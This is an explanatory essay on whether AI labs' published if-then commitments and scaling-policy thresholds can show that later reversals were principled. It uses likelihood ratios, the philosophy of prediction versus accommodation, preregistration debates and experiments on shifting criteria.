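# Conditions stated in advance as evidence that an AI lab changed course on principle

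## What AI labs have promised and what counts as a condition stated in advance

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Over the past decade they have published promises about how they will handle the dangers of their own work, such as holding back a model too dangerous to release, or stopping training until better safeguards exist. Most of these promises were voluntary, and labs have since rewritten or dropped some of them. A reversal is when an organization drops, weakens or contradicts a commitment it had published. The organization usually gives a reason, and outsiders have to decide how much that reason explains. To help them decide, they can check whether the lab had said beforehand what would make it change.

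### Charters, scaling policies and thresholds

A founding charter is a short statement of purpose and principles that an organization adopts early on, such as OpenAI's 2018 Charter. Charters are general and meant to last. A scaling policy is longer and more technical, and it ties a lab's safeguards to its models' abilities, so that more capable models get stronger precautions. "Scaling" means making models more capable by training them with more computing power and data. Anthropic's scaling policy is the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework serve much the same purpose.

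The central part of such a policy is the capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the lab has said stronger safeguards are needed. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

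The threshold is based on a simple form of promise called the if-then commitment, which *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) explains for newcomers. The developer commits that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay release or further development if it needs the time. Karnofsky had helped develop the idea in 2023 and wrote the paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The paper gives the example of a model that can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer of such a model must make sure that ordinary users can't easily get that help from it.

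The "then" in this example has two parts. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

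It is hard to tell when the "if" has been met. Karnofsky explains that the ideal test would give motivated people without expertise some basic equipment and the model, ask them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model, but nobody can run that experiment. Labs use stand-ins, which range from laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute to written questions about chemistry and biology, the most common kind. The written questions are much easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably safe in this respect, while one that passes may or may not be dangerous. A model can also look weaker than it is because the testers prompted it badly, or stronger because it had memorized similar problems. Some labs therefore leave a buffer and act when tests suggest that the threshold is near. The condition in the policy is that a novice could succeed,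 but labs measure test scores, so somebody has to decide which scores meet the condition.

If-then commitments are appealing partly because people who disagree about the future can accept the same one. Someone who expects the dangerous ability within a year thinks the promise will soon take effect, while someone who thinks the ability will never arrive expects the promise to require little beyond some testing.

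### How the policies spread

Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023. It defined a series of "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. By September 2024, Karnofsky could point to three relatively detailed frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

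By then, governments had taken up the idea. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists signatories including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Samsung, France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Companies without a safety framework agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

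In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, the companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to explain how they had chosen them, and to check how close their models were to them. "In the extreme", they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold. They also reserved the right to let their approaches evolve, and promised to be open about changes and explain them publicly.

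Delivery was uneven. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also counts at least twelve, more than double the number at the start of that year. METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories with no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. GovAI traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act partly to the published frameworks, but Anthropic (2026) still calls the RSP a "voluntary framework".

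Voluntary frameworks are easy to revise, and Anthropic has issued nine versions of its own. The dates and changes below come from the record on Anthropic's website, except those for version 3.4, which come from the policy document. METR's *Published company policies* lists the same nine versions.

- **1.0**, 19 September 2023: the first version, with the AI Safety Levels and the promise to pause.
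- **2.0**, 15 October 2024: a revision after one year, with six months between evaluations instead of three.
- **2.1**, 31 March 2025: a new threshold for help to state weapons programmes, and two AI-research thresholds in place of one.
- **2.2**, 14 May 2025: a footnote excluding sophisticated insiders from the scope of a security standard.
- **3.0**, 24 February 2026: a comprehensive rewrite, in which Anthropic removed the pause commitment.
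- **3.1**, 2 April 2026: a clearer AI-research threshold, and a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause.
- **3.2**, 29 April 2026: a larger role in external review for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body.
- **3.3**, 26 May 2026: a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.
- **3.4**, 8 July 2026: the latest version.

### Did the reason move the lab?

Suppose a lab makes a promise, later changes course, and explains that it has learned something new. The charitable reading is principled updating, meaning that the lab changed because of evidence or arguments that would have persuaded it whatever its interests. The other reading is that the explanation is a rationalization, and the lab changed course for some other reason, such as a competitor's launch or a shortage of money.

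Whether a lab changed course on principle depends on what it would have done with the same evidence and no commercial stake in the answer, which nobody can observe. Checking whether the lab's stated reason is true does not settle the question. A lab might say it is dropping a test because the test has become unreliable, and be right about the test, but actually drop it because the results were about to delay a product. A lab can also be sincerely moved by evidence that later turns out to be wrong, and that is still principled updating even though the reason was false.

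A lab can have a principled reason and a commercial reason to change course at the same time. Suppose a safety team finds that an expensive precaution is nearly useless in the same month that the sales department complains about its cost. Either the finding or the complaint might have been enough to end the precaution, so there may be no fact about which was the "real" reason. One can still ask whether the finding would have been enough without the complaint.

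It is also hard to say why a lab changed course because a lab has no single mind. Under version 3.4 of the RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the member of staff in charge of the policy) propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Several people therefore shape any revision, perhaps for different reasons. One may be persuaded by the evidence, while another worries about revenue and a third defers to colleagues. The published explanation is one they could all agree to publish, so it is not quite a report of what any of them thought. At most, then, calling a lab sincere can sensibly mean that its decision process would have produced the same change from the same evidence without the commercial pressure.

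### The parts of a stated condition

Outsiders cannot inspect a lab's motives, but they can read what it published earlier. A condition stated in advance is a statement, published before the lab changes course, that a given event would lead to a given response. To be useful to outsiders, it must specify the event and the response, and indicate who judges whether the event has happened.

An invented case shows the difference. A lab has promised to publish the weights of every model it trains, so that anyone can run them. One day it stops. Two years earlier it had put this on its website:

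> We publish the weights of all our models. If the national testing institute finds that one of them gives untrained people substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen, we will stop publishing weights within thirty days, beginning with that model.

Now take the same lab and the same reversal, but with nothing on the website beforehand. On the day it stops, a spokesperson offers this:

> Our approach to openness has always evolved with the technology, and we will continue to do what is responsible.

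The earlier statement has all four parts. A reader can look up whether the institute made such a finding, and whether the lab stopped within thirty days or had already stopped before any finding. The spokesperson's statement names no event, response or judge, and it came only after the change. It would fit equally well if the lab had stopped because it lacked money, or if it had started publishing more.

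Most real statements fall somewhere in between. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written by Anthropic's chief executive in November 2026, calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly on the ground that AI can be built safely, and adds in a parenthesis: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (Amodei, 2026). This states a response in advance, but the event that would trigger it is a change in the company's own beliefs, which only the company could report.

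At the other end, version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP describes the threshold for automated AI research in unusual detail. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of AI progress, relative to both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended pace it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. According to a footnote, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold a year at baseline, the combined gain is ninefold a year. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or roughly 81-fold.

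Even for this threshold, Anthropic is the judge. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this, but, as Zinner points out, outsiders received a verdict without enough of the forecasting evidence to assess it. Version 3.4 does require an outside review when a risk report covers models past this threshold and is heavily redacted, but the reviewers only comment and do not make the decision. Other companies have similar weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard published by an advocacy group in July 2026, found that the frameworks of five leading companies sometimes lacked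 numerical thresholds, which leaves the event vague, and sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority, which leaves either no judge or the lab as judge.

The weak part can instead be the promised response. According to Karnofsky's description of the 2024 frameworks, OpenAI would deploy a model only if its risk score after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would develop it further only if the score was "high" or lower. Google DeepMind defined comparable danger levels but left the safeguards for each to be decided case by case. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment "or implement additional protocols", which might mean only better early-warning tests. Even an outsider who knew that a model had reached one of these levels would not have known what Google DeepMind had promised to do.

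The Seoul companies' promise to give public reasons when their approaches change is useful, but it is not a condition stated in advance, though it is easily mistaken for one. It takes effect only after a company has decided to change, and it doesn't rule out any change beforehand. A company could fully keep the promise by giving a reason it had never made public before.

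## Why a condition stated in advance can be evidence of sincerity

The invented lab described earlier promised to stop publishing its models' weights within thirty days if the national testing institute found that one of them helped untrained people make a dangerous pathogen. Suppose the institute announces such a finding in March and the lab stops in April, and that a competitor that published no condition also stops in April and explains in May that it had been worrying about pathogens. The lab that published its condition seems to have earned more trust. The argument for this has three premises, and all three have exceptions.

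### The argument

The first premise is that a sincere organization tends to know what would change its mind. If the lab published weights because it thought the benefits to outside researchers were greater than the risk of misuse, then a large enough rise in that risk would remove its reason for publishing, and somebody at the lab should be able to write down roughly how large. Working that out takes effort, as it does when scientists preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data. *Why I like preregistration and it's not about p-hacking* (2025), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, recommends the practice partly because it involves constructing a hypothetical world, simulating data from it and trying out the analysis on them. A lab could do something similar by imagining that it had received the institute's report and deciding what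 it would do next.

The second premise is that an organization seeking an excuse tends to find its reason late. A shortage of money or a competitor's launch often comes without much warning, and the lab doesn't need an excuse until then. It then picks the most respectable reason available. *The Costs of HARKing*, a blog post by the psychologist Mark Rubin, illustrates this kind of reasoning with a Texas sharpshooter who fires at a barn wall, paints targets around the bullet holes and tells his friends he is a good shot.

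The third premise is that a narrow condition fits only a small share of the reversals a lab might make. An excuse picked in a hurry will therefore seldom match a condition the lab published two years earlier, so a reversal that does match is more probable if the lab is sincere than if it is making excuses. How strongly the match supports sincerity depends on how much more probable it is.

### What a match is worth

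The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one hypothesis over a rival. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. An observer multiplies their starting odds on the two hypotheses by this ratio to get the new odds. Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI labs, so the numbers here are only illustrative.

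Suppose an observer begins with even odds that a lab which has just reversed itself is sincere. Assume that a sincere lab's reversal has a 0.5 chance of matching a narrow condition the lab had published, since sincere labs also change course for reasons they did not foresee. If the lab is making excuses, assume the chance is 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, so a match moves the odds of sincerity from 1:1 to 5:1, a probability of about 0.83.

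Now suppose the lab had written only that it would revisit its approach "if circumstances change significantly". Almost any reversal would fit that condition. A sincere lab's reversal might fit it with probability 0.9 and an excuse-making lab's with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio is then 1.125, so a match raises the probability of sincerity only from 0.5 to 0.53.

| Condition | Chance of a match if sincere | Chance of a match if making excuses | Probability of sincerity after a match | Probability of sincerity after no match |
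|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Vague | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

A lab's defenders are likely to forget the last column. If a lab published a narrow condition and then reversed itself for some other reason, the observer has to use the probabilities of a mismatch, which are 0.5 for a sincere lab and 0.9 for one making excuses. The ratio is 0.56, so the probability of sincerity falls to 0.36.

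If a match raises the estimate, a mismatch has to lower it. Before checking, the observer expects a match with probability 0.3, the average of 0.5 and 0.1. The estimate therefore has a 30% chance of rising to 0.83 and a 70% chance of falling to 0.36, which averages out to the 0.5 the observer began with. If a mismatch left the estimate unchanged, the observer could expect to trust the lab more merely by deciding to check, which is absurd. So anyone who cites a match as a sign of good faith has to accept a mismatch as a sign against it, though usually a weaker one, because mismatches are more common.

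Observers who see the same evidence may still disagree about whether to believe the lab, because their starting odds also matter. After a match with the narrow condition, an observer who gave the lab a 20 percent chance of being sincere raises that estimate to 56 percent, while one who started at 80 percent raises it to 95 percent.

### Many loose clauses

A lab can look far-sighted by publishing a lot of conditions. Suppose it publishes ten, each loose enough to cover 15 percent of the reversals it might make, and that the conditions are independent of one another. The chance that none of them covers a given reversal is 0.85^10, or about 0.20, so together they cover about 80 percent of possible reversals.

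A single clause of this kind would be fairly good evidence. If a sincere lab matched it half the time and an excuse-making lab 15 percent of the time, a match would raise the observer's probability that the lab is sincere from 0.5 to 0.77. With ten clauses, the excuse-making lab matches at least one 80 percent of the time. Even if the sincere lab does so 90 percent of the time, a match raises the probability only to 0.53, the same as for the vague condition. The lab's announcement may quote only the clause that matched, and readers may then give it as much weight as a clause that stood alone.

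Real clauses won't be independent. Ten that overlap heavily will cover less than 80 percent, while seven are enough to cover everything if a careful drafter keeps them from overlapping.

The same calculation applies to statistical tests. Rubin (2024) calculates in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity* that a researcher who runs three tests, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, and reports whichever one succeeds has a 14 percent chance of a false alarm. The general formula is 1 − (1 − α)^k, where α is the false-alarm rate of each test and k is the number of tests. Small choices in an analysis add up in the same way. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Mariusz Maziarz cites a simulation by Simmons and colleagues in which flexibility over five details, such as which outcome to measure and when to stop collecting data, raised the false-alarm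 rate from 5 percent to over 60 percent.

This can happen without the lab planning it. A well-meaning admirer who searches the lab's charter, policies and ten years of interviews after a reversal will probably find a sentence that fits. The fair procedure is to decide which documents qualify and count the conditions in them before looking for a match.

### Whether it matters which came first

Philosophers of science have argued for nearly two centuries about the very similar question of whether a fact supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theorist already knew the fact and built the theory to fit it. They call the second case accommodation.

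According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance, and so must be true. John Stuart Mill disagreed, dismissing successful predictions as "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and finding it strange that scientists should care about them. John Maynard Keynes later argued that Whewell's view is tempting because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other ground for it. On his account, that ground strengthens the hypothesis, and the timing adds nothing.

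Keynes's explanation hardly weakens the argument about labs, because the other ground is what an outsider wants to detect. A lab that named its condition two years early presumably had some reason for choosing it, since it had no reversal to defend at the time, and the early date is useful as evidence of that reason.

Patrick Maher made a related point with a thought experiment about coin flips. One person watches 99 flips, recites the results and predicts that the next flip will be heads. Another predicts all 100 flips before the first one, gets the first 99 right and has also predicted heads for the last. Nearly everyone would more readily bet on heads in the second case. The chance of guessing 99 flips correctly by luck is about one in 6 × 10^29, so the second person almost certainly has a reliable method, even if nobody can imagine what it is, while the first needed no method to recite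 known results. Maher's 1988 paper, *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, counts Leibniz, Peirce and Popper among those who shared Whewell's view.

If someone correctly calls 99 coin flips, that is evidence about the person, and it bears on their next call. Similarly, when a lab does what it said it would do in the circumstances it named, outsiders learn something about how it makes decisions, and therefore about its other promises. But a single matched condition is much weaker evidence, more like three or four correct calls in a row, which people sometimes manage by luck.

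Marc Lange changed the example slightly. If the 99 flips alternate between tails and heads, starting with tails, everyone can see the pattern. Both people will say that the 100th is heads, and nobody has a reason to prefer the one who predicted the flips. The early prediction is valuable only when the sequence appears to have no pattern and the method is hidden.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober reach a similar conclusion more mathematically in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. Real data contain errors, and a theorist who fits a theory too closely to the data also fits the errors, which is called overfitting. The resulting theory matches the existing data well but predicts new data badly. Hitchcock and Sober imagine Penny Predictor, who builds a theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, and Annie Accommodator, who builds hers on all of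 it. If both theories are available, one can score each for likely accuracy by taking the logarithm of the probability that its best-fitting version gives to the data and subtracting the number of adjustable parameters. Given those scores, it no longer matters which theorist made predictions. But if nobody can see the theories or how they were built, Penny's success is evidence that hers is better.

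Outsiders can't inspect how a lab reached its decision, so they are like someone judging Penny and Annie without seeing their theories. If they had the board's minutes and could trust them, the date the condition was published would matter much less.

Peter Lipton's explanation concerns fudging, which means forcing a theory into an unnatural shape to save it. Chemists once believed that burning substances gave off a material called phlogiston. When they learned that some substances gain weight as they burn, some proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. Anyone can in principle see that this is contrived, but the author of a fudge may find it natural and others may be unsure, so it is a useful warning to know that the theorist was already aware of the awkward fact. A lab's explanation of a reversal can go wrong in the same way, because the people writing it may come to find a contrived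 explanation natural after several drafts.

John Worrall has defended the most useful view for reading lab policies. His *Prediction and accommodation revisited* argues that how well evidence confirms a theory depends on whether the theorist needed that evidence to fill in a detail the theory left open. Worrall explicitly denies that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first. For example, the wave theory of light does not by itself fix the wavelength of sodium light. A physicist can calculate it from the pattern of bright and dark fringes in an experiment, but then the fringes support the completed theory only if there is independent reason to believe that light is a wave.

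A condition such as "if circumstances change significantly" lets the lab decide later what counts as significant. If a competitor releases a model and the lab then calls this a significant change, the match is evidence of sincerity only to someone who already believed the lab had meant something like this all along, even if the condition was written years earlier. A condition with a number, a named institute and a deadline leaves the lab much less to decide afterward.

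Finnur Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, distinguishes the strong view that prediction is better in itself, which philosophers have widely criticized, from the weak and widely accepted view that prediction is a symptom of something else that favours a hypothesis. The argument about labs needs only the weak view, with the lab's decision process as the "something else".

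### Severe tests

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo holds in *Severe Testing* (2026) that data support a hypothesis only if the hypothesis has passed a severe test. This requires that the data agree with the hypothesis, and that the hypothesis would very probably not have done so well if it were false. On the illustrative figures, a lab that is only making excuses would match the narrow condition just 10 percent of the time, so matching it is a fairly severe test of sincerity. The same lab would match the vague condition 80 percent of the time, so matching that condition is a weak test.

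Mayo adds in a footnote that it is not enough to have "sincerely" tried to find flaws. The same is true of drafting, because a lab can write a clause carefully and in good faith and still publish one that almost any reversal would satisfy.

She thinks a hypothesis made to fit the data can still be well tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives her example of working out a class's average test score. The average is computed from the scores, but it could hardly fit them if it were wrong. By contrast, one study compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. It found some high correlations, but with so many comparisons, a few were likely to turn up by chance. An excuse found late is more like those correlations than the class average, because somebody has gone through the available reasons and kept one that looked good.

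Mayo also has two objections to likelihood ratios that apply to the calculation above. One is that the ratio ignores how somebody came to choose the hypothesis. She quotes the statistician George Barnard's remark that for any hypothesis there is always a rival on which things "just had to turn out the way they actually did", and this rival gives the observed result a probability of 1. For labs, one can mostly meet the objection by defining the observation as "at least one of the lab's ten clauses matched", which has a probability of 0.8 if the lab is making excuses, rather than "this clause matched", which has a probability of 0.15. The probability then accounts for the search through the clauses, but calculating it requires knowing that there were ten.

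Her other objection, that a likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses that may both be wrong, is harder to answer. Seeing one white swan is infinitely better evidence for "90 percent of swans are white" than for "all swans are black", but it does very little to establish the 90 percent. "Sincere" and "making excuses" may likewise both be wrong. A lab might follow its published conditions because its lawyers fear the consequences of breaking them. That lab isn't making excuses, but it isn't updating on principle either, since it would ignore the same evidence if it could do so safely.

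Suppose the observer gives each of the three possibilities a probability of one third, and the lab with nervous lawyers matches a narrow condition as often as the sincere one, with probability 0.5. After a match, the probability of sincerity is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.5), or 0.45, which is higher than 0.33 but well below 0.83. The probability of the excuse-maker falls to 0.09, but principle and fear of embarrassment remain equally likely explanations. That may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the lab will keep its word, but it does matter for judging whether the lab changed course on principle.

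Karl Popper, who introduced the idea of a severe test, measured severity differently. In Rubin's account, Popper divided the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge by its probability given background knowledge alone. This ratio is 0.5 / 0.3, or 1.7, for the narrow condition and 0.9 / 0.85, or 1.06, for the vague one. Popper also thought that the probability of the evidence beforehand should be well below one half. Only a match with the narrow condition meets this requirement, with a probability of 0.3 compared with 0.85 for the vague one.

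Popper's measure of severity depends on the logical relations between hypothesis, evidence and background knowledge. When the hypothesis is that a lab acted on principle, the background knowledge includes the date on which the lab wrote its condition. If the lab wrote the condition the day after the event, the two would match whatever the lab's motives were. The match would have a probability of 1 on every hypothesis, and Popper's measure would give it no weight. Rubin argues that preregistration doesn't help anyone assess severity in Popper's sense, because the measure doesn't depend on what the researcher privately planned. That may be right for a theory in psychology, but it doesn't apply to a lab's conditions, because their date affects the measure.

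### Preregistration and its critics

Preregistration is the closest thing science has to a condition stated in advance. It is largely a response to a habit that Norbert Kerr called "hypothesizing after the results are known" in *HARKing* (1998). A researcher looks at the results, thinks of a hypothesis that fits them, and writes the paper as if the hypothesis had come first.

*The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) argues for publishing a study's plan beforehand. In its example, a researcher predicts that a treatment will "improve health", measures five health outcomes, sees an improvement in one and decides that it was the most relevant one all along. The researcher may not be cheating, because people misremember what they expected and come to believe that they predicted what they only explained afterward. The paper argues that good intentions are not enough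 to prevent this, so researchers file the plan with an independent registry, which keeps a copy that they can't quietly revise.

*On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* also points out that HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) can be unintentional, which is a reason to be careful with the word "excuse". Somebody at a lab who has a commercial reason to want a change may read the safety evidence and sincerely believe it supports the change more strongly than it does. That person would be rationalizing without lying. A dated statement is useful here because it does not depend on anyone's honest recollection, and it could correct the lab's own staff as well as inform outsiders.

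Defenders of preregistration agree that detail is essential. According to *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, the more specific and falsifiable a registered claim is, the more one can infer from its success. The evidence on whether preregistration improves published research is mixed, but critics mostly object to the theory behind it.

Szollosi and colleagues, in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, reject both the claim that preregistration solves statistical problems and the more modest claim that it prompts researchers to think harder. They argue that a test is only as informative as the connection between the theory and the statistical model meant to represent it, and that registering the test in advance doesn't improve a poor connection. Lakens (2025), who defends preregistration, complains in lecture slides that its critics attack it for opposite reasons. That may be true,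 but it doesn't answer Szollosi and colleagues' objection.

The criticism does identify a gap in the argument about labs. A condition can be narrow, dated and exactly matched, and still have nothing to do with why the lab made the promise. Suppose a lab had written that it would stop publishing weights if it moved its headquarters to another country, and then it moved and stopped. A lab making excuses would rarely produce that match by accident, but the match gives no sign that the lab responds to evidence about danger. Unless the event in the condition would undermine the original reason for the promise, the match shows only that the lab follows its own rules.

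Rubin also criticizes plans that researchers may depart from. Nosek and colleagues accept that departures are sometimes sensible. In their example, a researcher named Jolene discovers that some infants fall asleep during her study, which her plan had not mentioned. They say she should report the change and her reasons so that readers can judge its effect. Rubin replies that if the rules allow sensible departures, nobody knows how many different analyses the researcher might have run if the data had been different. That number is k in the formula for the false-alarm rate, 1 − (1 − α)^k, so the rate is also unknown.

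Labs that keep a general power to amend their policies have the same problem. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to let their approaches evolve, so an outsider who reads one of their conditions can't tell how many other reasons for a reversal the company would have thought legitimate. Still, Rubin's conclusion that a flexible plan is no more transparent than no plan seems too strong here. Outsiders would not know about a departure if the lab had published nothing, but a published plan lets them at least ask about it, as Jolene's readers can ask about the sleeping babies.

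### How the premises can fail

Sincere organizations do not always know what would change their minds. Nobody foresees some of the events that ought to change a lab's course, and a person can care about something for years without working out what would make them give it up. Maziarz cites observers of a preregistered Dutch clinical trial who saw the researchers make some decisions without considering alternatives. The researchers could not have registered those decisions because they had not noticed making them.

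If foresight is that poor, a sincere lab's reversal might match a narrow condition only 20 percent of the time instead of 50. With the excuse-making lab still at 10 percent, a match raises the probability of sincerity to 0.67, and a mismatch lowers it only to 0.47. An observer should therefore hold a mismatch against a lab more when the relevant events were predictable. A lab that had been running a test for three years should have known what would make it stop trusting the test, but it may have had no idea how a future government would behave.

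The premise that excuses come late is more doubtful, because an organization can plan an excuse in advance. Maziarz describes "pre-hacking", in which researchers who know what result would get them published choose a design likely to produce it, register that design, and then follow it. Nosek and colleagues give a cruder case, in which a researcher registers a series of rules for discarding data and commits to stopping at the first one that produces a significant result. They note that this is easy to detect, at least for anyone who reads the registration.

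A lab that foresees commercial pressure can do the same by writing a condition it expects to come true. "We will relax this rule if a competitor releases a comparable model without it" may be a sincere judgement about when the rule stops being useful, or a way out that the lab already expects to use. If such planning raises an excuse-making lab's chance of a match from 0.1 to 0.4, the likelihood ratio falls from 5 to 1.25, and a match with even a narrow condition raises the observer's probability that the lab is sincere only from 0.5 to 0.56.

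A narrow condition can still be easy for an insincere lab to meet. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable the event looked when the lab wrote the condition, and on whether the lab would welcome the response. If the lab expected the event and the response would let it do something profitable, the condition is weak evidence of sincerity, however exact the wording. The evidence is better when the event was uncertain and the response would go against the lab's interests. Popper admired the theory of relativity because its specific predictions could have turned out false, and a lab can take a comparable risk by promising something it would rather not have to do.

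The lab may also be able to make the event happen, or to announce that it has. Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage over prediction where fraud is concerned, because a scientist who builds a theory to fit existing data has no need to fake the data, while one who has already committed to a prediction has a motive to do so. A published condition gives a lab the same motive. If the lab has written that it will drop a precaution if its own tests show the precaution to be useless, it has something to gain from tests that show this. A lab that had written nothing could drop the precaution without distorting its tests.

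It therefore matters a great deal who decides whether the condition has been met. If an independent institute decides, the lab can choose any condition it likes but can't control the verdict. If the lab decides, and it is looking for an excuse, it can declare the condition met nearly whenever it wants, so the likelihood ratio in favour of sincerity falls towards 1 or even below it. Publishing the test data would help, since outsiders could then check the verdict.

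### Sincere and wrong

A match can support the claim that a lab acted sincerely without supporting the claim that it acted well. Suppose the testing institute's technicians mixed up two sets of results in March, and the model in fact gave untrained people no useful help. The lab, which had no way of knowing this, stopped publishing weights within thirty days, as it had promised. It acted sincerely and consistently, but it deprived researchers of its models without any benefit.

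The condition itself can also be foolish. A lab might announce that it will drop a safety test if a year passes without an accident, and then do so. If accidents of that kind happen once in twenty years, a year without one is likely whether or not the test does any good. The lab has still kept its word, and may well have been sincere.

When the question is whether a decision was right, critics of preregistration have the stronger argument. Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, distinguishes historical transparency, which lets readers compare what researchers did with what they had planned, from contemporary transparency, which lets readers compare it with everything else the researchers could have done. Researchers provide contemporary transparency by explaining their current choices clearly, publishing their data and materials, and showing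 whether their conclusions hold under other reasonable analyses. If a researcher planned to use Test A but used Test B, Rubin thinks readers should ask whether Test B is a good test and leave the reason for the switch to historians.

Whether the lab was right to stop publishing weights depends on how dangerous the model is, how much researchers lose without the weights, and whether a smaller restriction would have worked. A competitor that published no condition in advance can address these questions just as well as the lab that did, because stating a condition has no bearing on how dangerous the model is. If the competitor has better evidence, its decision is better supported.

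Outsiders often have to look at a lab's past conduct because they want to know whether to rely on its other promises. Most of those promises concern situations that have not yet arisen, so there is no evidence about them to inspect. Outsiders therefore need to know how the lab behaves when keeping a promise becomes inconvenient. Good reasons for the latest decision do little to help, since a lab with able staff can usually find good reasons for what it wanted to do anyway.

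## Evidence from experiments, medical trials and central banks

The probabilities used so far for AI labs are only illustrative. Better evidence comes from other fields where people set their criteria before they knew the facts. Psychologists have tested this with people choosing between job applicants and with executives managing a failing product. Medical journals and regulators have long required it of clinical trials, and in 2012 and 2013 two central banks tied their interest rates to unemployment figures.

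### Hiring criteria that follow the candidate

Uhlmann and Cohen's *Constructed Criteria* (2005) describes three experiments in which participants assessed men and women for jobs associated with one sex. An applicant for police chief, for instance, was either streetwise with little formal education or well educated with little street experience. Participants gave more weight to whichever credentials the applicant of the favored sex had, so education seemed more important when the man was the educated one. They did this even though they did not think that men and women had different strengths. When participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared, so the shifting criteria had probably helped cause it and were not just an explanation added afterward.

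Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, found the same habit in six studies of gender and race bias in job and college applications. Participants inflated the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had, and so appeared unbiased to themselves and others.

These experiments differ greatly from a company revising its policy. Participants judged invented applicants, had nothing at stake, and applied their criteria soon after choosing them, so the criteria had no time to go out of date. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants also committed to their criteria without knowing which applicant the criteria would favor, whereas a lab writing a condition usually has some idea of which outcome it would prefer.

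### Stopping rules for failing projects

By the time a lab reconsiders a promise, it has usually built plans around its current course. Researchers who study "escalation of commitment" ask why people keep investing in something that is failing, and whether a rule set in advance helps them stop.

Pala, Vriens and Vennix give a typical example in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*. Students played a long-serving director of a supermarket chain who had strongly supported a discounting strategy, and could invest up to €1 million in it. Those who later received no help with their decision invested about €775,000 on average at first, and about €624,000 after hearing that the strategy was performing badly. Those who were shown a diagram of how the factors affecting the business were related invested about €433,000 at that second stage.

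*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared six ways of making people more responsive to bad news. One was to have them set minimum targets and say that missing the targets would lead to a change of policy. By Pala and colleagues' account, people who did this invested less after bad news. So did people whom the experimenters had made less anxious about justifying themselves, and people who expected to be judged on how they made the decision rather than its outcome. Carefully listing the pros and cons of each option did not help.

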